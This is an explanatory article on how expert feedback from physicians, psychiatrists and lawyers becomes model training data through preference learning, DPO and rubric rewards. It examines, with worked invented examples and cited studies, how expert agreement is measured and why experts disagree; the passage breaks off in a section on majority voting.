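# Keeping expert feedback consistent, reliable and auditable when it is turned into model updates

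## How expert feedback becomes a change in a model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A long first round of training on large amounts of text gives the model its general knowledge, and shorter later rounds shape how it answers people. Developers pay physicians, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to judge what the model writes, for use in these later rounds. Expert feedback means any judgement by such a specialist that somebody intends to use to change the model. A model update is the change this further training makes to the weights.

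Anyone who trains a model on expert feedback has to decide what to do when the experts disagree, notice when an expert's standards have changed, trace a change in the model back to the feedback behind it, and show that the new model does what the experts meant. These problems all begin in the steps that turn an expert's opinion into a change in the model's weights, because those steps lose much of the opinion.

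We will use an invented example throughout. Three physicians, A, B and C, read the same 400 answers that a model wrote to people describing symptoms. They pass or fail each answer based on whether it tells the user to seek urgent care when the symptoms call for it. The developer then trains the model on their verdicts. In one answer, the model recommends a dentist to a 58-year-old man who has an aching jaw and has been sweating since breakfast. All three physicians fail this answer because jaw pain with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack. Many of the other 399 answers are harder to judge.

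### Forms of feedback

Pass or fail is the simplest kind of rating. A physician could also score each answer from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, which gives the developer more information. But people often do not know how to turn the quality of an answer into a number, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores also vary more between raters than comparisons do, and they change with the order in which the answers appear.

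In a pairwise comparison, the expert only has to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Most developers train on comparisons, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training from human feedback. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Rating forms usually offer degrees of preference, such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers then commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. This makes the training data the same whether a physician thought the losing answer could kill the patient or found it slightly wordy. The winning answer may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

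Casper and colleagues illustrate a possible effect of this loss with a small calculation. Suppose a rater always values one type of answer at 1. Answers of a second type are worth 10, but the rater recognises their value only 40% of the time and otherwise scores them 0. The second type averages 4 by the rater's own scores but loses 60% of the comparisons, so a model that learns from comparisons will come to favour the worse type.

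Instead of judging the model's answer, an expert can correct it or write an ideal one. This takes more effort, and the expert's own skill limits the quality of the result. A written critique explains what is wrong and why, so it provides a lot of information for the time it takes, but ordinary language is imprecise and hard to convert into a score. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading outputs. Its criteria can have weights, and the expert who writes it sets the standard before anyone sees the answers.

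### Routes into the weights

Developers can use ideal answers with the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model the question and the expert's text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that text. The developer could also use the pass verdicts of A, B and C this way, by training only on the answers that passed, but the model would then learn nothing from the failed answers.

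Comparisons usually go through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which outputs people would judge better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard sequence: supervised fine-tuning, then the reward model, then reinforcement learning. The reward model gives every answer y to a question x a number r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

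P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that tells the man with the aching jaw to call an ambulance, and 0.5 to the one that sends him to a dentist. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and the formula predicts that 82% of comparisons will favour the ambulance answer. The prediction depends only on the gap of 1.5, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the physician's choice. It is about 0.20 if the physician prefers the ambulance answer and 1.70 if the physician prefers the dentist answer, in which case the scores move much further.

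In the reinforcement learning phase, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the language model gave at the start, and its scores are unreliable for very different ones. The physicians take no part in this phase, and the language model learns any errors the reward model has made about their views.

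Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. For any reward function, mathematics gives the exact language model that would do best under it, allowing for the penalty on drift. Turned round, the same equation gives the reward function for which a particular language model would be the best:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

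Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability before this training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is equal for both answers to a question, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model can then be trained directly, as a simple classification task, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have more effect on the update. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or outperformed reinforcement learning in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It could use the verdicts of A, B and C only where two of the 400 answers reply to the same question and one passed while the other failed.

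Rubrics have a route of their own, in which an automated grader, a language model that applies the criteria in place of a human expert, scores each fresh answer and reinforcement learning raises the score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

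Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues gave a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding pitfalls. In an invented rubric for the man with the aching jaw, telling him to call an ambulance is essential, explaining that jaw pain can come from the heart is important, asking about his medicines is optional, and falsely reassuring him is a pitfall. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about the ambulance earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66, but all three physicians would fail it. Weights therefore need as much expert attention as the criteria do. Gunjal and colleagues also found sums with fixed weights brittle, and got their best results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

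Their study also compares several routes, which is rare. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on health questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Fine-tuning on expert answers gave a score of 20.4%. Reinforcement learning on an automated grader's overall rating gave 23.9%, or 31.7% when the grader could see a reference answer. Training with physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, and training with rubrics drafted by a language model from reference answers gave 35.9%. The order is plausible, but the test favours the models trained with rubrics because it grades answers with the same kind of rubric. The results are therefore weak evidence of which route would work best when the final judge is a physician reading the whole answer.

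Critiques can also take this route once someone turns them into criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at the investment company Vanguard, for a model that rewrites users' questions before a document search. Experts graded about 100 rewrites 0, 1 or 2 and explained each grade. The researchers distilled the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked the automated grader against expert grades from the same sample before training the model.

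The researchers wanted graded scores because their algorithm learns from differences between several attempts at one task. If a model makes eight attempts with a 10% chance of success on each, all eight fail 43% of the time, and a yes-or-no reward then gives it nothing to learn from. Their combined reward adds an automatic measure of search success to the experts' criteria. It produced usable differences in 44% of groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% for a yes-or-no reward. Retrieval improved by up to 6.7% over training on sparse rewards. However, the experiments used a public set of general questions, so they do not yet show that the expert criteria help with financial documents.

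The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes using rubric rewards to train models where answers can't be checked automatically, and to supplement the automatic check where they can. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Advice on urgent care is an example of the first use, since no program can check whether the man should have gone to hospital.

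### One standard, fixed in time

The reward r(x, y) in the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the question and the answer, not on who judged or when. The usual method therefore assumes that all judges apply the same standard, with some random error, and that this standard does not change over time.

Suppose physician A always prefers "call an ambulance" to "see your doctor today" for a certain set of symptoms, and physician B always prefers the opposite. With equal numbers of comparisons from each, the best fit gives both answers the same reward, as it would if both physicians had chosen at random. If a third physician, C, sides with A, two thirds of the comparisons favour the ambulance and the gap in reward settles at about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards recommending an ambulance to everyone with those symptoms. B may have a good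 reason, such as the harm that needless emergency visits do to frail patients, but only B's choices affect the reward. If A works alone and changes her mind halfway through the year after reading a new guideline, the reward model likewise averages her earlier and later preferences.

Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental limits of the method, since people's preferences depend on context and change over time. They write that current practice treats differences between evaluators as noise, so the majority wins. Earlier studies they cite found only 63 to 77% agreement among annotators, or between annotators and researchers. They also cite a proof that binary preferences alone are not enough to recover a mixture of different reward functions. A developer who wants to separate A's standard from B's, or A's spring standard from her autumn one, therefore has to record who gave each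 verdict and when.

Direct preference optimization uses the same formula and makes the same assumption. Supervised fine-tuning has a different problem. If A and B write conflicting ideal answers, the model learns to give sometimes one and sometimes the other. A rubric also imposes a single standard, but B can read it and object to its wording.

### Consistency, reliability, validity, auditability

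Feedback is consistent if the same answer gets the same verdict regardless of which expert judges it or when. Inter-rater agreement measures how closely different experts' verdicts on the same item match, and intra-rater agreement measures how closely one expert's verdicts match when they judge the same item again. Reliability is the share of variation in the judgements that comes from differences between the items rather than between raters or occasions. Validity is whether a judgement measures what it is supposed to measure. An update is auditable if an outsider can establish from the records which judgements went into it, who gave them, under which instructions, and how they were processed.

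The judgements behind an update can have any one of these four qualities without the other three, as some invented variations on the work of A, B and C show.

Suppose 40 of the 400 answers leave out urgent advice that the patient needed, but the physicians are in a hurry and pass nearly everything. Each fails two answers, and no two physicians fail the same one. Any two of them then agree on 396 of the 400 answers, an excellent-looking 99%. But the verdicts vary only because of who was judging, so reliability is zero, and at least 34 of the 40 dangerous answers have passed. If the developer also kept no log, the update is consistent but neither reliable nor auditable.

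Scores can be reliable without being consistent. Suppose the three physicians score answers from 0 to 100, using the whole scale and always landing within a few points of each other. They seldom give the same number, so if the pass mark is 70, whether a borderline answer passes depends on who reads it. The scores are still highly reliable because nearly all the variation comes from differences between the answers. But if the physicians were in fact responding to how stern each answer sounded, the scores are not valid, and the updated model will give needlessly alarming answers to people with colds. If the developer stored only the average scores, nobody outside the developer's team can find out why.

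Feedback can be valid even when its reliability is low and it can't be audited. Suppose tired physicians ask themselves exactly the right question but judge correctly only 60% of the time, with errors that lean neither way. If half the answers are faulty, any two physicians agree on 52% of them, hardly better than chance, and only 4% of the variation in the verdicts reflects the answers. With enough verdicts, the errors cancel and training still moves the model the right way, even if the developer has lost every record of who judged what. Validity still requires some reliability, because verdicts with none are pure noise.

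An update can be auditable and still be worthless in every other respect. For example, the physicians may have clicked at random. If the log holds every verdict, name, time stamp and version of the instructions, an outsider can at least discover this, perhaps within an afternoon.

### OpenAI's clinician programme

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the large-scale use of expert feedback in an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update concerned conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, of suicidal thinking or self-harm, or of unhealthy emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI describes a five-step process in which it maps the kinds of harm, begins to measure them, asks outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions and policies, trains the model and changes the product to reduce the harm,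 and measures again. Much of this process relies on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to ideal and undesired behaviour in them. The taxonomies serve partly as rubrics, both for teaching the model and for testing it.

The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed. Some wrote ideal responses or analysed the model's responses, while others rated the safety of responses from different models or advised on the general approach. OpenAI does not disclose which contributions entered the training data and which were used only for testing, and it says of the training method only that it "post-trains" the model.

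Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 and older models. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an earlier model, in difficult conversations about serious mental health symptoms (677 responses), 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm (630) and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance (507). Clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which includes some agreement that would occur by chance.

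OpenAI also ran automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92% on mental health, from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. Non-compliant responses on mental health therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. Comparing this drop with the clinicians' 39% cannot show whether the automated grader is too lenient, because the automated tests compared the new GPT-5 with the GPT-5 of August 2025, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI published no clinician score for the August model and no automated score for GPT-4o from these tests.

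According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores partly reflect the choice of cases. The addendum also lists nearly identical scores for mental health and emotional reliance, but these are the share of responses without disallowed content, and such responses can still fall well short of what a clinician would want.

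OpenAI discloses almost nothing about how it combined the clinicians' judgements. It does not say how many clinicians read each response, or whether it settled disagreements by majority vote, by a senior clinician's ruling, by taking the more cautious verdict or by dropping the response. When clinicians disagree this much, the choice of method could change both the training data and the reported falls of 39 to 52%.

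### Laboratory accounts from 2026

Newer accounts report larger numbers of experts but give no more detail about method. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that more than 1,000 physicians helped curate health training data, but does not explain what they did with it. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), mental health experts helped decide when the system should write a short safety note about an earlier conversation and how long the model should use it. Their judgement shaped the policy as well as the training, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much the experts agreed.

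OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the work of A, B and C. More than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, judging, among other things, whether the model should more directly encourage someone to seek care. OpenAI says that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria that researchers use to measure the models. On the page for its healthcare products, OpenAI also says that physicians' feedback has "directly informed model training". Neither page explains how a physician's verdict leads to a change in the model's weights, or what happens when another physician disagrees with it.

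When faults are rare, high agreement alone is weak evidence that experts' ratings are reliable. Before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physician advisers tried 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to OpenAI's figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. When only four responses in a thousand fail, physicians could agree almost perfectly without ever noticing the same fault. An outsider would need the individual ratings to tell whether this had happened. Open models offer little help, because as of 2026 Lambert knows of none whose developers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

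## Measuring how far experts agree

Anyone with the individual verdicts can start by counting how often two experts agreed. Suppose A and B, from the invented example, mark the criterion on urgent care as met or not met for each of the 400 answers. Both say "met" on 270 answers and "not met" on 40. Only A says "met" on 60, and only B does on 30. They agree on 310 of the 400 answers, or 77.5%.

Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for chance. A says "met" 82.5% of the time and B 75%. If they had assigned verdicts at random at those rates, both would have said "met" on about 62% of the answers and "not met" on about 4%, for a total agreement of 66.25%. Correcting OpenAI's 71 to 77% for chance would require knowing how often each clinician called a response desirable.

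### Correcting for luck

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters have got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, kappa is (0.775 − 0.6625) / (1 − 0.6625), or 0.33, so their agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect. Their kappa could not have reached 1, because A passes 30 more answers than B. They can agree on at most 370 answers, which would give a kappa of 0.78. Kappa therefore reflects both a general difference in leniency and disagreements about particular answers.

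Kappa also becomes unstable when almost every item gets the same verdict. The hurried physicians described earlier each failed two answers out of 400, never the same one, so any two of them agreed 99% of the time. Yet their kappa is −0.005. Had they failed just one answer in common, it would have been 0.50. The same problem arose with real ratings in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how well a language model extracts legal issues from court decisions. Two annotators scored 28 issues from 1 to 5 and gave most of them the same high score. They agreed exactly between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating, but kappa was uninformative. The researchers relied instead on Gwet's AC2, which assumes less chance agreement when ratings pile up in one category and never fell below 0.93.

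Each such statistic rests on an assumption about how people would guess, and the assumption can matter more than the ratings. Here are the verdicts of A and B under five measures (AC1 is the version of AC2 for categories without an order):

| Measure | Assumption about guessing | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | No guessing | 0% | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each physician guesses "met" at their own rate | 66.3% | 0.33 |
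| Krippendorff's alpha | Both guess "met" at their combined rate | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Randolph's kappa | "Met" and "not met" are equally likely guesses | 50% | 0.55 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing is rarer when verdicts lean one way | 33.5% | 0.66 |

A developer could honestly report agreement of 0.33 or 0.66 for the same 400 pairs of verdicts, depending on the measure. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) applied two of these measures to the same ratings of health answers and found that Randolph's kappa was generally modest and Krippendorff's alpha generally poor. An agreement figure means little unless the developer also names the measure and publishes how often each expert gave each verdict.

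Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For A and B, it is 1 − 0.225/0.335. With two raters and yes-or-no verdicts, alpha hardly differs from kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of raters and missing verdicts, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that nobody should draw conclusions from ratings with an alpha below 0.67. Negative values can be misleading because alpha pools everyone's scores to calculate the disagreement expected by chance. If one physician gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither physician's scores fall when the other's rise.

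For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability directly:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

If A scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they rank the answers identically and their scores have a correlation of 1. But this ICC is 0.77 because it counts B's strictness as error. (Other versions ignore a constant difference.) If the best and worst answers are removed, A and B still differ by one point on each remaining answer, yet the ICC drops to 0.50 because those answers are more alike. A low ICC can therefore mean that the experts disagree a lot, or that they disagree a little about answers of similar quality.

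An ICC for one rater also differs from an ICC for the average of several. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade written legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor was 0.58, and that of all 17 averaged was 0.96. The second number follows from the first by a standard formula, k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), where k is the number of raters. The higher figure measures how consistent the average grades would be from one panel to another, not whether any two of the professors would give a student the same grade.

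### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

Most of these complications appear in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which has become a strong argument against treating expert labels as ground truth. In the study, four language models each answered 90 invented mental health prompts. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 responses on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model wrote which. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The others covered correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness, and boundaries, meaning how clearly the response conveys the limits of an AI and advises professional help when needed. Before they started, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

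The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, below the common threshold of 0.40 for fair reliability. Averaging their ratings raised the ICC only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero on four factors and lowest on boundaries, at −0.203.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance of a response's three ratings from their mean. It was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thinking, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Responses that might reinforce hallucinations were slightly more disputed than those on suicide, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicide and ADHD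 is probably real but small, at 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 lie an average of 0.44 points from their mean, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 lie an average of 0.67 points from theirs. So even on suicide the psychiatrists were typically one or two points apart. Their overall averages ran from 3.64 to 4.19, which suggests that they thought most responses were fairly good. Some of the poor ICCs may therefore come from a narrow spread of quality, as in the invented example after the best and worst answers were removed.

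The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries has no such explanation. The first psychiatrist gave an average score of 3.82 on this factor, the second 3.54 and the third only 2.13. The third gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), including 96% of those the first had given a 4.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. The first looked mainly for direct harm and was satisfied if a response avoided it. The second worried that a safe response could be so cold that the person would close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, whereas the first thought it enough for a response to recommend professional help and not pose as therapy.

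Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies. Further calibration or discussion cannot resolve it, because there is no correct answer to discover and an expert would have to abandon a defensible view. As the second psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers add that longer training might only teach the experts to conform. If one expert gives a 4 and another gives a 2, the average is a 3, which neither believes is right.

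### Could anything have resolved it?

The ratings on boundaries show a stable difference in standards, but that difference may have been fixable. The rubric's second level, "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", combines two separate faults. Its fourth level requires a clear role statement and a recommendation of professional care. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither level. A psychiatrist who focuses on the missing disclaimer will give it a 2, and one who focuses on the referral will give it a 4, which is roughly what happened. If the form had asked separately whether the response disclosed that it came from an AI, strayed into diagnosis, and recommended professional help, the three psychiatrists might well have agreed on all the answers. They would still have differed on whether a disclaimer is essential, but someone could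 have decided that in advance and written it into the form, because experts can apply a rule they would not have chosen themselves.

Alpha can be negative just because one rater gives almost everything a 2 while the others mostly give 3s and 4s. The negative value is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low.

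A mistake about the harm scales also weakens the case that the psychiatrists had coherent philosophies. In their results, Jafari and colleagues write that higher harm scores mean more harm. They therefore describe the third psychiatrist, who had the highest averages (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood), as consistently strict, finding the responses both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did. But their appendix defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm on one scale and no likelihood of harm on the other. The rating screen showed those definitions, and the methods section also makes 5 the best score on every factor. If the psychiatrists followed the definitions, the third found the responses the least harmful and was strict mainly about boundaries and empathy, while the second, who averaged 3.94 and 3.96, was the strictest about harm.

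The design could not have shown that the disagreement was irreducible. Each of the three raters held a different philosophy, so the effect of a philosophy can't be separated from the effect of the person who held it. One calibration session failed, but nobody tried a second session or a revised rubric. The interviews took place after the rating, so the raters may have found principled reasons for what were only habits. Jafari and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere than in their main conclusion. They call their result an "existence proof" that needs replication and acknowledge that better calibration might address some of the remaining differences.

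Experts reached much better agreement in a study of a similar subject. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide. Three raters from a rotating group of six psychologists, counsellors and family therapists assessed each conversation. Their answers to 30 specific items on a form determined a category, such as best practice or high potential for harm, on each of five dimensions. On the disputed question of disclaimers, the form specified that a chatbot that never mentions being an AI is suboptimal but has low potential for harm. Alpha across the five dimensions was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

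The comparison is not a fair experiment. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form. They received training, calibration and feedback after every 30 conversations, so Jafari and colleagues could reply that the clinicians had learned to conform. The clinicians still disagreed on about a quarter of the dimension ratings, most often because one rated a response as best practice and another as having high potential for harm. But clinicians can evidently agree on responses about suicide far more often than the three psychiatrists did, at least when someone has already decided what the rubric should count as a fault.

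### Where the variation lies in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 criteria. Each case combined a prompt, a response and a criterion, and usually had two judges. The physicians found the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Those rates give a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.38, close to the 0.33 of our invented A and B.

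Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. They call the 2.4% an ICC, but it measures the raters' share of the variance rather than the items', so a low value is desirable. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

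Borgohain and Mariathas interpret these figures with terms from the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a general difference in strictness, as when physician A passes more answers than physician B. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. A might be lenient in general but strict about answers that send frail patients to hospital needlessly. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when A fails an answer on Monday that she would have passed on Friday. The 2.4% corresponds to level noise. Borgohain and Mariathas assign the 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise, which they could not separate because no physician judged the same case twice.

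The 81.8% must also include real differences in quality between responses, because the statistical model had no term for the individual response. About 22% of pairs of physicians disagree, and for yes-or-no verdicts half of that, 0.11, is the variance among physicians judging the same case. The total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation, including the 2.4%, which is a lot but less than 81.8% suggests. Real differences between responses judged on the same criterion make up a little over 20%.

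Their most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more when the prompt lacked information or was ambiguously worded. A separate group process had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases when the prompt involved no uncertainty and on 13.4% when medicine itself had no clear answer. They split on 28.0% when the prompt was incomplete or ambiguous, which multiplies the odds of disagreement by 2.55. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study described how this could happen: a rater has to imagine who will receive the response, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." If a message mentions chest pain but no age, one rater may picture a man of 70 and another a student of 20.

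The comparison is between different prompts, though, rather than versions of the same prompt with and without the missing detail, so prompts that leave things out may be harder to judge for other reasons. The categories also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so filling every gap would probably leave most disagreements unresolved. Still, the result weakens the common assumption that experts disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain. Physicians can agree that a question has no clear answer and also agree on whether the response admits it.

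### Why the individual matters more in one study

Who did the rating made almost no difference in HealthBench but seemed decisive among the psychiatrists. This is partly because of the form of the judgement. On a five-point scale for empathy or boundaries, each rater has to decide what a 3 means, and a stricter rater can lower every score. On a yes-or-no criterion, a slightly stricter rater changes only the verdicts on borderline responses. The number of raters also matters, because one unusual rater can dominate the results in a group of three but has little effect in a group of 186.

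But the 2.4% also understates the influence of individual physicians, because the model gives each one a single figure for strictness across all criteria. An overall figure can hide large differences on particular criteria. The third psychiatrist's overall average was 3.64, close to the second's 3.76, because high scores for harmlessness offset very low ones for boundaries. On boundaries alone the two were 1.41 points apart. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, this variation accounted for about half of the 15.8% they had attributed to the criteria. Individual physicians therefore matter mostly through how they read particular criteria, and a developer who looks for biased experts by comparing their overall pass rates will miss most of this influence.

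### Agreement among lawyers

The form of the judgement affects lawyers' agreement too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to complete 30 legal tasks at excellent, good and intermediate levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers then scored the results with detailed rubrics for some tasks and compared pairs of documents for others. Rankings from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for the rubric scores. Each comparison took 1.9 minutes, while scoring with a rubric took 4.7.

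The results for individual lawyers were weaker than the totals. They chose the better document 66.9% of the time and matched the majority of the other lawyers on 66.2% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. The rubric scores were not very consistent either, and Nagl gives the reliability among those raters as 0.44. The lawyers may also have relied on a superficial cue, since the better documents were generally longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 further comparisons in which the worse document was the longer one, and estimated that length could account for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better document beyond chance. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a thorough document needs more space. But if lawyers simply like long documents, they will agree with each other for a reason that has little to do with the law, and a model trained on their choices will write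 at length.

Lawyers generally agree more when the questions are more specific. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers reached an alpha of 0.87 using rubrics that broke a case down into a tree of legal issues. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts agreed 11% better on correctness when they checked an answer point by point than when they gave it one score out of five. In a German mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one. However, splitting up a judgement can lose information, and Nagl warns that coarser labels raise agreement partly for that reason. For example, physicians would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer contains the word "hospital", but that would be nearly useless for deciding whether the patient needed to go to one.

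### Which disagreements would better instructions remove?

Before training on the verdicts of A and B, a developer would like to sort the 90 answers on which they disagree by cause. Some disagreements may come from a vague criterion, others from missing facts about the patient, inattention, or a real difference over how much needless alarm is acceptable. Better instructions could fix the vague criterion, and a fuller case description could supply the missing facts. A rule can make A and B apply the same standard, even though no wording will make them value the same things.

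In a small Thai study of bar-exam essays, also in Nagl's review, three examiners reached an alpha of only 0.36 overall, but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. This suggests that agreement depends partly on how explicit the instructions are, so a developer could start with the criteria that leave the most to the grader's judgment. In HealthBench, criteria with more evaluative wording also produced more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of it.

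Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict from each case whether physicians would disagree about it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model that used simple features, such as the length of the response, scored 0.58. One that used a numerical representation of the full text scored 0.485. The text of a case therefore seems to be of little use for predicting disagreement, and is unlikely to explain it.

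A trial would give a firmer answer. The developer could rewrite the criterion and show the 90 split answers to new physicians, half using the old wording and half using the new. The old-wording group is essential because agreement would probably improve even if the new wording did nothing. The developer chose those answers because A and B split on them, and some of those splits were accidents that a new pair of physicians would not repeat. A third group could receive the patient's age and medical history with the old wording, which would show how much of the disagreement came from missing information.

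Such a trial tests one rewrite at a time, and each rewrite requires another round of expert work. Where the experts remain split, the developer cannot tell whether they hold different values or the wording still needs work. There is still no reliable way to predict from the first round of verdicts which of the 90 answers need a clearer question and which need a decision about whose view the model should follow.

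## Deciding what to train on when experts disagree

The simplest way to settle the 90 answers on which A and B disagree is to ask C and follow the majority. Suppose C sides with A on 60 of them and with B on 30. The majority then matches A's verdicts on 370 of the 400 answers (92.5%) and B's on 340 (85%). If the developer had hired a different third physician, who sided with A on only 30, the two percentages would swap. Even with the same verdicts from A and B, at least 30 of the 400 training labels would change, and as many as 90 if this physician disagreed with C every time.

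Every disputed label therefore depends on who happens to be the third physician. The developer has other options, but each assumes something about why the experts disagree.

### Majority votes and averages

Voting works well when the experts are all looking for the same right answer and make independent mistakes. If three physicians are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, and disappears if they always do.

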